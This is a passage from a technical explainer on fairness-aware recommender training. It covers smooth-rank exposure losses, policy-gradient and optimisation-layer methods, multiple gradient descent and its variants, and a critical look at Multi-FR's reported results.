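With thousands of items, each probability is tiny, and so are the differences that go into the logistic function. Multi-FR's larger MovieLens dataset has 3,574 films, so the average probability is 0.03%. At a temperature of 0.1, every comparison comes out near 0.5, so all the films nearly tie in the middle of the list. A film with ten times the average probability has a smooth rank of about 1,764, while an average film has 1,787. With a patience of 0.8, their exposures are so small that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

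To reach a smooth rank below 1, a film needs a probability of about τ × ln(number of films). This is 82% at a temperature (τ) of 0.1, 8% at 0.01 and 0.8% at 0.001. At 0.1, at most one film in each ranking can reach the top, whatever the noise. Large catalogues therefore need low temperatures, but then only near-ties have a useful gradient.

The 2022 paper reports a temperature of 0.1 and a catalogue of 3,706 films, yet its recommender, trained on exposure losses alone, reached an NDCG@50 of 0.27 when α was 10. The paper's code probably calculates the ranks differently from the printed formula, for example by rescaling the probabilities first. Engineers who copy the formula should check that the smooth ranks resemble the real ones.

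### Learning from sampled rankings

Policy-gradient training avoids smooth ranks altogether. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train a Plackett–Luce policy by drawing rankings, scoring each one exactly and making the good ones more likely. The method relies on an identity from reinforcement learning:

gradient of expected quality = average over drawn rankings of (quality − baseline) × gradient of ln(probability of the ranking)

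Only the probability of a ranking needs to be differentiable, and the Plackett–Luce formula for it is. The quality score can be anything computed from a finished ranking.

The baseline is the average quality for that search or consumer, and it reduces the noise in the estimate. Suppose that only the second of two items is relevant and the policy puts it on top 40% of the time. The DCG is 1 when the relevant item is on top and 0.63 when it is not, for an average of 0.78. Subtracting this average gives +0.22 for rankings with the relevant item on top and −0.15 for the others. Without the baseline, both values would be positive, and training would need many more sampled rankings to tell them apart.

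Exposure is also an average over rankings, so the same method works for fairness. Singh and Joachims maximise

average quality − λ × average unfairness

One unfairness measure counts only cases where a more relevant item gets more exposure per unit of relevance than a less relevant one. This avoids penalising rankings in which exposure cannot be exactly proportional to relevance.

*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) extended this approach to biased and noisy feedback such as clicks. People rarely click on items they don't see, so raw clicks favour the items the old system ranked highest. The usual correction divides each click by the probability that the person looked at that position. If a quarter of people look at a position, a click there counts as four.

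Computing the gradient exactly would require going through every possible ranking. Policy gradients estimate it from samples instead, but their main weakness is that they need many of them. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) introduced a better estimation method called PL-Rank. A policy gradient uses only the quality of the whole ranking, while PL-Rank also uses the structure of the Plackett–Luce model and of the ranking measure. In Oosterhuis's experiments, PL-Rank needed fewer samples and less computing time, and it reached better results sooner.

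### Training through a fair allocation

A fairness penalty does not guarantee fairness, because training can still trade some fairness for better quality. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2021) presents SPOFR, a system that instead puts the linear programme used by re-rankers inside the model. A neural network predicts the relevance scores, and the programme turns them into a table of position probabilities in which no group's average exposure differs from the overall average by more than a chosen limit.

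Its loss, called regret, is the quality lost through wrong predictions:

regret = true quality of the best fair policy − true quality of the fair policy chosen from the predicted scores

Regret has the same problem as sorting. The best table stays the same while the scores move a little, then suddenly changes. Kotary and colleagues therefore use a smoother upper bound on the regret, called the SPO+ loss. For each list of items, training repeats these steps:

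1. The network predicts a score for each item.
2. The linear programme finds the best fair table for the true relevance.
3. The programme finds another table for 2 × (predicted score) − (true relevance).
4. For each item, the system subtracts its expected position weight under the true-relevance table from its weight under the other table. The difference serves as the gradient for that item's score.
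5. Ordinary gradient descent passes this back to the network.

Suppose two items have true relevance of 1 and 0, there is no fairness limit, and the position weights are 1 and 0.63. If the network predicts 0.4 and 0.6, step 3 ranks the items using −0.2 and 1.2, which puts the wrong item first. The differences in step 4 are −0.37 and +0.37, so gradient descent raises the relevant item's score and lowers the other's. If the network predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted order is right, but step 3 uses 0.2 and 0.8, which still puts the wrong item first, so training continues. It stops only when the predicted gap exceeds 0.5, half the true gap. This margin makes the order less sensitive to small errors.

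Kotary and colleagues tested SPOFR on lists of 20, using data on loan applicants and results from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They compared it with the policy-gradient system of Yadav and colleagues and with DELTR, which penalises unequal exposure only in first place. SPOFR stayed within its fairness limit for every search and usually produced more relevant rankings than either. The other two systems, which rely on penalties, could be fair on average while favouring one group in some searches and the other group in others. A heavier penalty did not reliably make them fairer. SPOFR guarantees fairness only on average across the rankings that its policy might draw for a search, so a single ranking can still favour one group.

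SPOFR lost very little quality even under strict fairness limits, though the researchers suggested that the test data might be too easy. They also showed that perfect relevance predictions would be optimal under every fairness rule. Training through the linear programme can therefore help only because predictions are imperfect, by concentrating on the errors that would change the fair ranking. The experiments do not measure this benefit, because they leave out the obvious comparison with a network trained for accuracy alone, with the same programme applied afterwards.

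SPOFR solves a linear programme for every list, which is slow, but it needs fewer passes through the data. The table gives the times for the loan data, using a version of SPOFR that reuses earlier solutions.

| Training lists | SPOFR | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 passes of 39 seconds | 29 passes of 5 seconds |
| 50,000 | 1 pass of 202 seconds | 18 passes of 28 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1 pass of 398 seconds | 18 passes of 60 seconds |

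On the largest dataset, SPOFR finished in about 7 minutes and the policy gradient in 18. SPOFR is unlikely to keep this advantage with long lists, because its probability table has 400 entries for 20 items but nearly 13 million for Multi-FR's 3,574 films, and the platform must solve the programme again for each visitor.

Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, replace the fairness limit with a reward. An ordered weighted average sorts the groups' exposures from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, exposures of 0.25 and 0.75 score 0.40, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, so moving exposure to the worse-off group raises the score. Their system, SOFaiR, chooses the policy that maximises

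(1 − λ) × expected quality + λ × ordered weighted average

The system has no fairness limit to satisfy, so it can use the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs only one sort per step. It first smooths the average, which has a kink wherever two groups change places. The steps produce the mixture of rankings directly, so the system doesn't have to break down a table afterwards.

In tests on lists of up to 100 search results, SOFaiR was about as fair as SPOFR and, on the longest lists, more than ten times as fast. It also worked with three to seven groups. Dinh and colleagues found that SPOFR's fairness limits were impossible to satisfy in most of their tests with more than two groups, although Kotary and colleagues had reported results for up to seven groups on the same search data. Unlike SPOFR, however, SOFaiR does not let users set an exact fairness limit.

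A related method, from *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021), treats training as a game between two players. One chooses fair ranking probabilities to maximise quality. The other chooses the relevance values that would make those rankings look worst, but must match the average features of relevant items in the training data. The resulting rankings rely less on individual labels that may be wrong. Memarrast and colleagues report better quality than earlier methods when the fairness requirement is strict.

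SPOFR and SOFaiR are fair only to groups of items. Dinh and colleagues state that their approach does not extend to two-sided fairness, because training treats each search separately. The calculation must include many consumers at once to compare groups of consumers, or to let a producer's high exposure in one person's list make up for low exposure in another's. Multi-FR averages over a batch of consumers, so it can train for fairness to both sides, but it does not guarantee fairness in each list.

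### Joint learning compared with re-ranking

The main argument for joint learning is that a re-ranker may be unable to recover from unfair relevance scores, as Memarrast and colleagues point out. For example, a job site might use unbroken employment as a sign of a good candidate, although it is a poor indicator for people who have taken parental leave. A re-ranker receives only the resulting low scores and can move the whole group up. A model trained with a fairness penalty can learn to rely less on the misleading feature, which also improves the order within the group. Singh and Joachims report that their method identified and avoided biased features.

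This argument is weaker when data are missing. If a niche film has few interactions, the fairness loss can raise its scores, and the accuracy loss will direct the increase towards the users it seems to suit best. But neither loss can identify users who would like the film if the data contain no sign of their interest.

Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) identify a limit on joint learning in *Scoring Is Not Enough*. Many jointly trained systems still score each item and sort by score, but an item's fairest position can depend on the other items in the list. Suppose a list contains one item from firm A and two from firm B, all equally relevant, with position weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If items from the same firm have the same score, A's item must come first or last. The table shows the gap between the two firms' average exposure per item.

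| Place of firm A's item | Firm A | Firm B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The fairest place for A's item is the middle, but no fixed score can put it there. Random scores do not solve the problem if each ranking has to be fair by itself, because even the best Plackett–Luce policy puts the item in the middle only about a third of the time, for an average gap of 0.42. A re-ranker can take the whole list into account and put the item in the middle every time. In the researchers' experiments, a re-ranker that kept several promising partial lists as it built the ranking from the top came much closer to the best possible trade-offs than learned scores did.

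In this example, the problem disappears if exposure is added up over many visits, as in Multi-FR's loss, because a random order then gives all three items the same total exposure. Singh and colleagues report that scores can also be insufficient when fairness is measured across many searches. However, their analysis assumes the system knows every item's true relevance, so it leaves out the errors that joint learning is meant to reduce. A platform has more reason to re-rank if its scores are accurate, and to change the training if they are biased.

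Joint learning also changes what a score means. After training with a fairness loss, a high score may reflect a consumer's interest or a producer's need for exposure. If the platform also uses these scores to decide, say, which notifications to send, the fairness loss will change those decisions too. A re-ranker keeps relevance scores separate from exposure adjustments, so engineers can see how much relevance each consumer gives up.

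The largest practical drawback of joint training is that, unlike a re-ranker, the model must be retrained for each setting of the weights. In the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues tried six values of α for a single pair of objectives. Trying every combination of six values for each of four fairness losses would take 1,296 training runs, unless the training procedure could set the weights itself.

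## How does multiple gradient descent balance several objectives?

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) adjusts how much weight each objective gets at every training step. It calculates a separate gradient for each objective, then finds weights for which the combined update lowers all the losses at once, if such an update exists. Engineers therefore don't have to decide beforehand how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but they have little control over the trade-off they end up with.

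### When gradients conflict

Two trainable numbers are enough to show how gradients conflict, though real recommenders have many thousands. Suppose the accuracy loss has the gradient g₁ = (2, 0) and the producer loss has the gradient g₂ = (−1, 1). Lowering the first number would improve accuracy but make exposure less fair. The second number affects only the producer loss.

A training step subtracts a small multiple of an update vector d from the model's numbers. If η is the step size,

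change in loss i ≈ −η × (gᵢ · d)

The dot product gᵢ · d combines two vectors in the same way as a relevance score combines two embeddings. If the dot product is positive, it equals the rate at which the loss falls. The approximation is accurate only for small steps.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90°, which makes their dot product negative. Here, g₁ · g₂ = −2 and the angle is 135°. An update based on the accuracy gradient alone lowers the accuracy loss at a rate of 4 but raises the producer loss at a rate of 2.

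Equal weights do not solve the problem. A descent step using the average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5), lowers the accuracy loss at a rate of 1 but, to first order, leaves the producer loss unchanged.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply. Conflict alone is not harmful, because a small step along the average gradient still lowers the total loss. A much longer gradient, however, dominates the average. Because of the curvature, the step then improves the dominant objective less than expected from its gradient and harms the other more than expected. In a two-parameter example with all three conditions, the optimiser Adam stalled before reaching the best solution.

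### Finding a direction that lowers every loss

MGDA considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, and picks the shortest one, called d. For two gradients, g₁ and g₂, these averages form the line segment between them, and d is the point on that segment closest to the origin.

If d is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. In any direction, the same weighted average of the rates at which the losses fall is then also zero, so no direction can lower every loss at a positive rate.

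If d is not zero, a small step against it lowers every loss. To see why, move a small fraction t of the way from d towards any gradient gᵢ. The result is still a weighted average of the gradients, so it cannot be shorter than d:

|d + t(gᵢ − d)|² = |d|² + 2t × d · (gᵢ − d) + t² × |gᵢ − d|² ≥ |d|²

When t is tiny, the t² term is negligible, so d · (gᵢ − d) cannot be negative. This means that

gᵢ · d ≥ |d|²

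Every loss therefore falls at a rate of at least |d|². Losses with a positive weight fall at exactly this rate, because the weighted average of all the rates is d · d = |d|² and no rate can be lower. This is why *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* describes the rates as often equal by construction.

With two objectives, the squared length of the average is a quadratic function of the first weight, w. Setting its derivative to zero gives

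w = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²

If the result is below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1 instead. In the example, g₂ − g₁ = (−3, 1), so w = (3 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.4. The combined vector is

0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)

Both losses now fall at a rate of 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, each falls by about 0.04.

When gradients point in similar directions, MGDA may use only one of them. If the producer gradient were (1, 0.5), the formula would give w = −0.6, so MGDA would set w to 0 and follow the producer gradient alone. The accuracy loss would still fall at a rate of 2, and the producer loss would fall at a rate of 1.25.

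Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, had already presented a method that needs no preset weights and becomes ordinary gradient descent when there is only one objective. It makes the slowest of the improvements as fast as possible, with a penalty on long updates:

choose d to maximise (the smallest gᵢ · d) − |d|² / 2

This gives the same vector as MGDA. The smallest of several rates equals their lowest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the slowest. For any fixed weights, the best d is the weighted average of the gradients, and the formula then equals half the squared length of d. The shortest weighted average therefore gives the lowest value. *Fast Line Search for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) explains that the two approaches are dual forms of one problem.

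Désidéri developed the shortest-vector version in a 2009 research report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, which grew out of design problems with two competing engineering disciplines. Later researchers usually cite the journal article by Désidéri (2012), *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*.

### Three or more objectives

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA to neural networks that learn several tasks at once. With three or more gradients, there is no simple formula for the shortest average. They find it with the Frank–Wolfe method, which Do and colleagues used to allocate exposure. Here, the only unknowns are the weights:

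1. Calculate the dot product of every pair of gradients and start with equal weights.
2. Find the objective with the lowest rate of improvement under the current combined vector.
3. Use the two-objective formula to find the shortest mixture of the combined vector and that objective's gradient.
4. Change the weights to match this mixture, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

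Suppose the example also has a consumer loss with gradient (1, 2). The weights and rates below are in the order accuracy, producer, consumer.

| | Weights | Combined vector | Rates of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.67, 1.00) | 1.33, 0.33, 2.67 |
| Round 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.00, 1.00, 2.00 |
| Round 2 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.80, 0.40, 2.00 |
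| Round 3 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.13 | (0.12, 0.84) | 0.24, 0.72, 1.80 |
| Final result | 0.40, 0.60, 0.00 | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.40, 0.40, 1.40 |

The consumer loss gets no weight because it already falls faster than the other two. MGDA recalculates the weights at the next training step, so the consumer loss can regain weight if it starts falling more slowly.

Once the dot products are available, this procedure takes little time however large the model is. Calculating the gradients takes longer because each objective requires its own backward pass through the model. Sener and Koltun shortened this step for networks in which one large shared part feeds a small separate part for each task. They choose the weights using the gradients with respect to the shared part's output, then make a single backward pass through the shared part. In a test with 40 facial attributes, this cut training time from 430 hours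 to 16 without increasing the error.

Multi-FR would probably gain less from this shortcut because the part its objectives share is mostly the multiplication of embeddings. Most of the computation goes into the smooth ranks, which come afterwards.

### Why the scale of each loss matters

MGDA needs no preset weights, but its result depends on the units of each loss. If an engineer multiplies the accuracy loss by 10, its gradient becomes (20, 0). The weight on accuracy then falls from 0.4 to about 0.05, and the combined vector becomes (0.045, 0.950). Both losses fall at a rate of 0.90, which for accuracy is 0.09 in the original units.

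Scaling up the accuracy loss therefore gives accuracy a smaller share of the progress. A simple average of the gradients would instead be (9.5, 0.5), which improves accuracy quickly but raises the producer loss at a rate of 9. This is because the longest gradient dominates an average, whereas the shortest vector, which MGDA uses, stays close to the shortest gradient.

The losses in a recommender can differ widely in scale. In the earlier worked examples, the accuracy loss was 0.48 or 0.96, the producer loss was 0.085 and the consumer loss was 0.0116. If their gradients differed in similar proportions, MGDA would give most of the weight to the fairness losses simply because they are smaller.

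Engineers can correct for this by normalising the gradients before choosing the weights, such as by dividing each gradient by its length. In the example, this gives gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), weights of 0.5 each, and a combined vector of (0.15, 0.35). Multiplying the accuracy loss by 10 no longer changes the combined vector. Each loss falls at the same rate relative to the length of its gradient. Dividing each gradient by the current value of its loss would instead make the losses fall by the same percentage.

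*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sener and Koltun's code divides each gradient by both its length and the loss. LibMTL, an open-source library, offers all three options but leaves normalisation off by default. Two teams that both say they use MGDA may therefore be running methods that behave quite differently.

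Normalising the gradients does not change which points are Pareto stationary, because if some weighted average of the original gradients is zero, a weighted average of the normalised gradients, with different weights, is also zero. But it changes the path of training and therefore which stationary point training reaches. When engineers choose a form of normalisation, they decide what counts as equal progress on accuracy and fairness, even though MGDA appears to make that decision unnecessary.

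### MGDA in recommendation

Milojković, Antognini and colleagues (2020) introduced the MGDRec system in *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*. They credit Lin and colleagues with earlier using multi-gradient descent in e-commerce recommendation, for objectives that tend to improve together. MGDRec was meant to handle objectives with different scales and weaker links to accuracy. It divides each gradient by its loss's initial value, so every normalised loss starts at 1.

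The researchers trained a neural recommender on data from MovieLens and Amazon Books. In their first experiments, they combined accuracy with revenue. They computed the revenue loss by multiplying each item's errors in the accuracy loss by the item's price. With normalisation, MGDRec came closer than the other methods to the best result for each objective. Without it, MGDA did little better than training for accuracy alone. This is probably because prices made the revenue gradient much longer than the accuracy gradient but left it in a similar direction, so the shortest average was close to the accuracy gradient. Normalisation also improved a simple weighted sum considerably, so MGDA itself does not account for the whole gain.

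Their other experiment is closer to producer fairness. It aimed to recommend more documentaries, which few people watch, and achieved a large increase with little or no loss of accuracy. However, MGDA alone was not enough, and the researchers still had to decide how far to promote documentaries. They started from a model already trained for accuracy, added a weak preference for documentaries to each user's data, and limited the weights to stop the model from recommending only documentaries.

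Multi-FR applies MGDA to accuracy and to fairness for consumers and producers. All the objectives share the same embeddings. For each batch of consumers, the system calculates one gradient per objective, optionally normalises the gradients, uses Frank–Wolfe to choose their weights and updates the embeddings. Wu and colleagues report much fairer recommendations at almost the same accuracy.

### Why a stationary point may be a poor one

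Every Pareto optimal solution is Pareto stationary, but a stationary point may be far from optimal. For example, if all the embeddings in a recommender are zero, every relevance score is zero. Changing any single embedding leaves the scores at zero, because it is multiplied by embeddings that are still zero. All the gradients are therefore zero, so the model is Pareto stationary although it has learned nothing. Engineers avoid this point by starting with small random numbers, but training can stall at other, less obvious stationary points.

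Fairness losses can cause a similar problem. The producer loss is a squared distance, so its gradient shrinks to zero as exposure reaches the target. MGDA can then put all the weight on this loss, which makes the combined gradient zero. Training then stops, even if accuracy could still improve without making exposure less fair.

Progress slows long before that. If the producer gradient in the example shrank from (−1, 1) to (−0.01, 0.01), both losses would fall at a rate of only 0.0001, compared with 0.4 before. Dividing by the initial loss would not prevent this, because that number is fixed. Dividing by the current length of the gradient would keep the updates from becoming this small, but it would also magnify random errors when the gradient is close to zero.

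Wu and colleagues say Multi-FR's final solution is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, but MGDA supports only the weaker claim that it is stationary. They write elsewhere that a stationary solution can count as optimal "under mild assumptions". One sufficient condition is that every loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Losses based on multiplied embeddings are not strongly convex, as the example with zero embeddings shows.

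Even when every stationary point is optimal, the starting point can determine the trade-off. Take two losses that depend on two numbers, x and y:

L₁ = (x − 1)² + y²

L₂ = (x + 1)² + y²

The Pareto optimal points are those with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. If training starts at x = 0.5 and y = 1, the shortest weighted average of the gradients is (0, 2), so MGDA changes only y. Both losses fall at the same rate, but they are still unequal when MGDA stops at (0.5, 0), where they are 0.25 and 2.25. If training starts at x = −0.5 instead, the final losses are 2.25 and 0.25. Minimising the average of the two losses would lead from either start to (0, 0), where both losses are 1.

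### How PCGrad and CAGrad differ

PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), introduced by Yu and colleagues, changes the gradients instead of choosing weights for them. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) × gⱼ. In the example, the accuracy gradient becomes (1, 1), which no longer affects the producer loss, and the producer gradient becomes (0, 1), which no longer affects the accuracy loss. Their average is (0.5, 1). If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged. With more than two objectives, removing one conflict can create another, so PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it reduces both to zero and training stops, even if the average loss could still be reduced. Yu and colleagues argue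 that this is unlikely in practice because of the randomness in each batch.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, present CAGrad, which considers all updates whose distance from the average gradient is at most c times that gradient's length and picks the one that makes the slowest improvement as fast as possible. With c = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows very large, the direction becomes the same as MGDA's. In the example, for c between 0 and 0.5, the accuracy loss falls at a rate of 1 − c and the producer loss at a rate of c, so the engineer can see what the setting does. For any c below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss. In the example with x and y, it would therefore reach (0, 0) from either start. They also note that another main objective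 could replace the average, but leave this for future work. A platform could use accuracy, or a weighted sum that reflects its priorities.

The table compares the updates for the original pair of gradients. The balance between the two rates matters more than their size, because the step size can compensate for the vectors' different lengths.

| Method | Update vector | Fall in accuracy loss | Fall in producer loss |
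|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers disagree about whether such methods are worth the extra computation. Kurin and colleagues found no consistent advantage over adding up the losses, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that summing losses with fixed weights can miss some balanced solutions.

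### How small batches bias the weights

The proofs for MGDA assume exact gradients, but recommenders estimate them from small batches of data. Random errors in these estimates cancel out over many batches when the weights on the objectives are fixed, but not in MGDA, because its weights depend on the same errors.

Suppose the true accuracy gradient is still (2, 0), but half of the batches give (5, 0) and the other half give (−1, 0). The producer gradient is always (−1, 1).

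| Accuracy gradient | Weight on accuracy | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.19 | (0.14, 0.81) |
| (−1, 0) | 1.00 | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| Average of the two results | 0.59 | (−0.43, 0.41) |
| True gradient, (2, 0) | 0.40 | (0.20, 0.60) |

When the error reverses the accuracy gradient, MGDA gives that gradient all the weight. The average update raises the accuracy loss at a rate of 0.86, measured against the true gradients, whereas the correct update would lower it at a rate of 0.4. These errors are deliberately large, and smaller ones would do less harm. But Multi-FR chooses its weights directly from each batch, and a batch may contain only a few people from some of the seven age bands, which makes the gradients for consumer fairness especially noisy.

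*A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* proved that a version of MGDA with random gradients converges. Another version, SMG, relies on batches that keep growing during training, which becomes expensive. Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, introduced a correction called MoCo that works with batches of a fixed size. It keeps a running average of each objective's gradient:

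tracked gradient = (1 − β) × old tracked gradient + β × batch gradient

In the example, the batch gradient for accuracy is always 3 away from the true value. With β = 0.1, the typical error of the tracked gradient would be about 0.7, as long as the model changes slowly enough for old gradients to remain useful.

MoCo also changes the weights gradually instead of solving for them again at each step. It lowers the weight of each loss in proportion to

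rate of improvement + ρ × current weight

and then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. Losses that are falling slowly therefore gain weight relative to the others. The small constant ρ pulls the weights towards equality, which prevents sudden jumps when several sets of weights would give equally short vectors. The model then takes a step against the weighted average of the tracked gradients. The price is extra memory, because MoCo has to store a tracked gradient as large as the model's shared parameters for each objective.

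Fernando and colleagues prove that MoCo approaches a Pareto stationary point even when the losses are not convex. The general guarantee is weak, because halving its bound on the squared length of MGDA's combined vector takes 4,096 times as many steps. If the losses stay within fixed limits during training, halving the bound takes only four to six times as many.

In a small artificial problem with noisy gradients, SMG, PCGrad and CAGrad all failed to reach the Pareto frontier from some starting points, while MoCo reached it from every one. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, a single network learned to label objects and estimate distances. Its results were on average 9.9% worse than those of separate networks when trained with MoCo, 11.6% worse with CAGrad, 18.3% worse with PCGrad and 44.1% worse with MGDA. On a similar set of indoor images, MoCo and CAGrad performed about equally. In a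 test with ten robot tasks, CAGrad succeeded 83% of the time and MoCo 75%. Combining them gave 86%, but the gain over CAGrad alone is within the margin of error. None of these tests involved recommendation, and MoCo, like MGDA, gives engineers no control over which stationary point it reaches.

### Newer optimisers

*Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) combines norm-constrained oracles with entropic weight updates, which changes how an optimiser measures the size of an update and how it adjusts the weights. A norm-constrained oracle finds the best update within a size limit. Size can be ordinary length or another measure, such as the largest change to any single number in the model.

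An entropic update usually multiplies each weight by e^(−η × rate of improvement), where η is now the step size for the weights, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the two-objective example, equal weights lower the accuracy loss at a rate of 1 and the producer loss at a rate of 0. With η = 0.4, one update changes the weights to 0.40 for accuracy and 0.60 for the producer objective, almost exactly MGDA's solution. Unlike Frank–Wolfe, an entropic update never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so every objective keeps some influence on the next step.

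## How well does a complete system balance accuracy and fairness?

Multi-FR combines smooth ranks, fairness losses and MGDA in one recommender. Wu and colleagues released it in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2022. They described it as the first system to train for fairness to groups of both consumers and producers without weights set by hand. In their tests, it made recommendations fairer to both sides, though usually slightly less accurate. Much of this evidence relies on Multi-FR's own definitions of fairness, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

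### How the system trains

An engineer chooses a base model, which supplies the embeddings and the accuracy loss, then adds up to two consumer losses (for gender and age) and up to two producer losses (for popularity and genre). For each batch, the system calculates all the losses, uses MGDA to recompute their weights, and updates the embeddings.

Every five passes through the data, the system measures recall, the share of each consumer's held-back items that appear in the list. Training stops after 50 checks without an improvement in recall. Fairness doesn't affect when training stops, which probably helps protect accuracy. The researchers run the whole procedure five times and keep the run whose largest loss is smallest.

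In an early version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tracked the weights during training with two objectives. The accuracy loss received a fairly small weight, probably because it was roughly 10 to 1,000 times as large as the fairness loss and MGDA gives more weight to objectives with smaller gradients.

### The main results

The tests used two sets of film ratings and a sample of Last.fm listeners. The full Last.fm data, with about 360,000 listeners, was too large for most earlier fairness methods, so the researchers drew 25,000 at random and then removed those with little activity.

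| Data | Consumers | Items | Consumer groups | Producer groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens100K | 943 | 1,682 | Gender | Genre |
| MovieLens1M | 5,805 | 3,574 | Gender | Genre |
| Last.fm sample | 19,234 | 9,703 | Age | Popularity |

Wu and colleagues added Multi-FR to three base models: BPRMF and WRMF, which use matrix factorisation to learn embeddings from the table of interactions, and NGCF, a neural network that learns from the graph of links between consumers and items. They compared it with three re-rankers that used the same base models: FairRec, TFROM and FOEIR. Wu and colleagues set FOEIR, Singh and Joachims's linear programme, to give groups of items equal exposure. To save time, they had it rearrange only each consumer's top 100 items.

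The table shows results for MovieLens100K with BPRMF and ten-item recommendation lists. Consumer and producer disparity are Multi-FR's fairness losses, measured after training, and lower is better.

| System | Recall | NDCG | Consumer disparity | Producer disparity | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2152 | 0.2637 | 1.3580 | 1.2131 | 0.6919 |
| FOEIR | 0.1968 | 0.2473 | 1.2103 | 1.0023 | 0.6558 |
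| FairRec | 0.2049 | 0.2495 | 1.3627 | 0.9357 | 0.6325 |
| TFROM | 0.2037 | 0.2481 | 1.1703 | 0.9223 | 0.6138 |
| Multi-FR | 0.2055 | 0.2516 | 0.9877 | 0.8235 | 0.6027 |

Compared with the base model, Multi-FR reduced consumer disparity by 27% and producer disparity by 32%, while recall fell by 4.5%. Both disparities are sums of squares, so the typical gaps shrank less, by about 15% and 18%. Multi-FR was more accurate than all three competing methods in this test.

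Three datasets, three base models and two list lengths (10 and 20) give 18 such comparisons. Multi-FR had the lowest consumer and producer disparity in all of them. Its NDCG was less than 5% below the base model's in 17 of them, and less than 2% below in 10 comparisons.

The exception was Last.fm with BPRMF and lists of 20, where NDCG fell from 0.1892 to 0.1726, a loss of about 9%. TFROM lost only 3% in the same test. Multi-FR was fairer by its own measures, but it had the lowest NDCG of the five systems in all six Last.fm comparisons, so it did not dominate its rivals there. Each comparison includes only one result for each rival, so the results don't show which system would be fairest at equal accuracy.

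### How strong is the evidence for fairness?

Multi-FR is trained to reduce the same disparities that its main test scores measure, while its rivals have different aims. FOEIR has no term for fairness between consumers, and FairRec and TFROM aim for fairness to individuals rather than groups. These rivals might have done better on envy, minimum exposure or equality between individual consumers, but Wu and colleagues do not report scores for these.

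The Gini index is a more neutral test because Multi-FR does not train on it. Multi-FR had the lowest Gini index in all 18 comparisons, 8–17% below the base model's. The MovieLens results are the most persuasive because the producer loss compared genres, yet exposure also became more equal between individual films. In the test shown above, the share of recommendations going to popular films fell from 90% to 80%. A lower Gini index is less surprising on Last.fm, where the producer loss compared popularity bands.

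Multi-FR's advantage over TFROM, the strongest competing method, is much smaller on the Gini index, a neutral measure. Averaged over the 18 comparisons, Multi-FR's consumer disparity was 15% lower than TFROM's and its producer disparity 9% lower, but its Gini index was only 3% lower. This is partly because the disparity measures are squared, which exaggerates gaps.

FairRec's reported Gini index of 0.63 is hard to reconcile with its design. With 943 consumers, 1,682 films and lists of ten, the algorithm that Patro and colleagues describe would guarantee almost every film five appearances. These would fill 89% of all places, so the Gini index could not exceed about 0.12. The tested version may have used a much lower guarantee or chosen from a shortlist of items, but the published settings include neither. The full version would have spread exposure far more evenly than Multi-FR, probably with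 a greater loss of accuracy.

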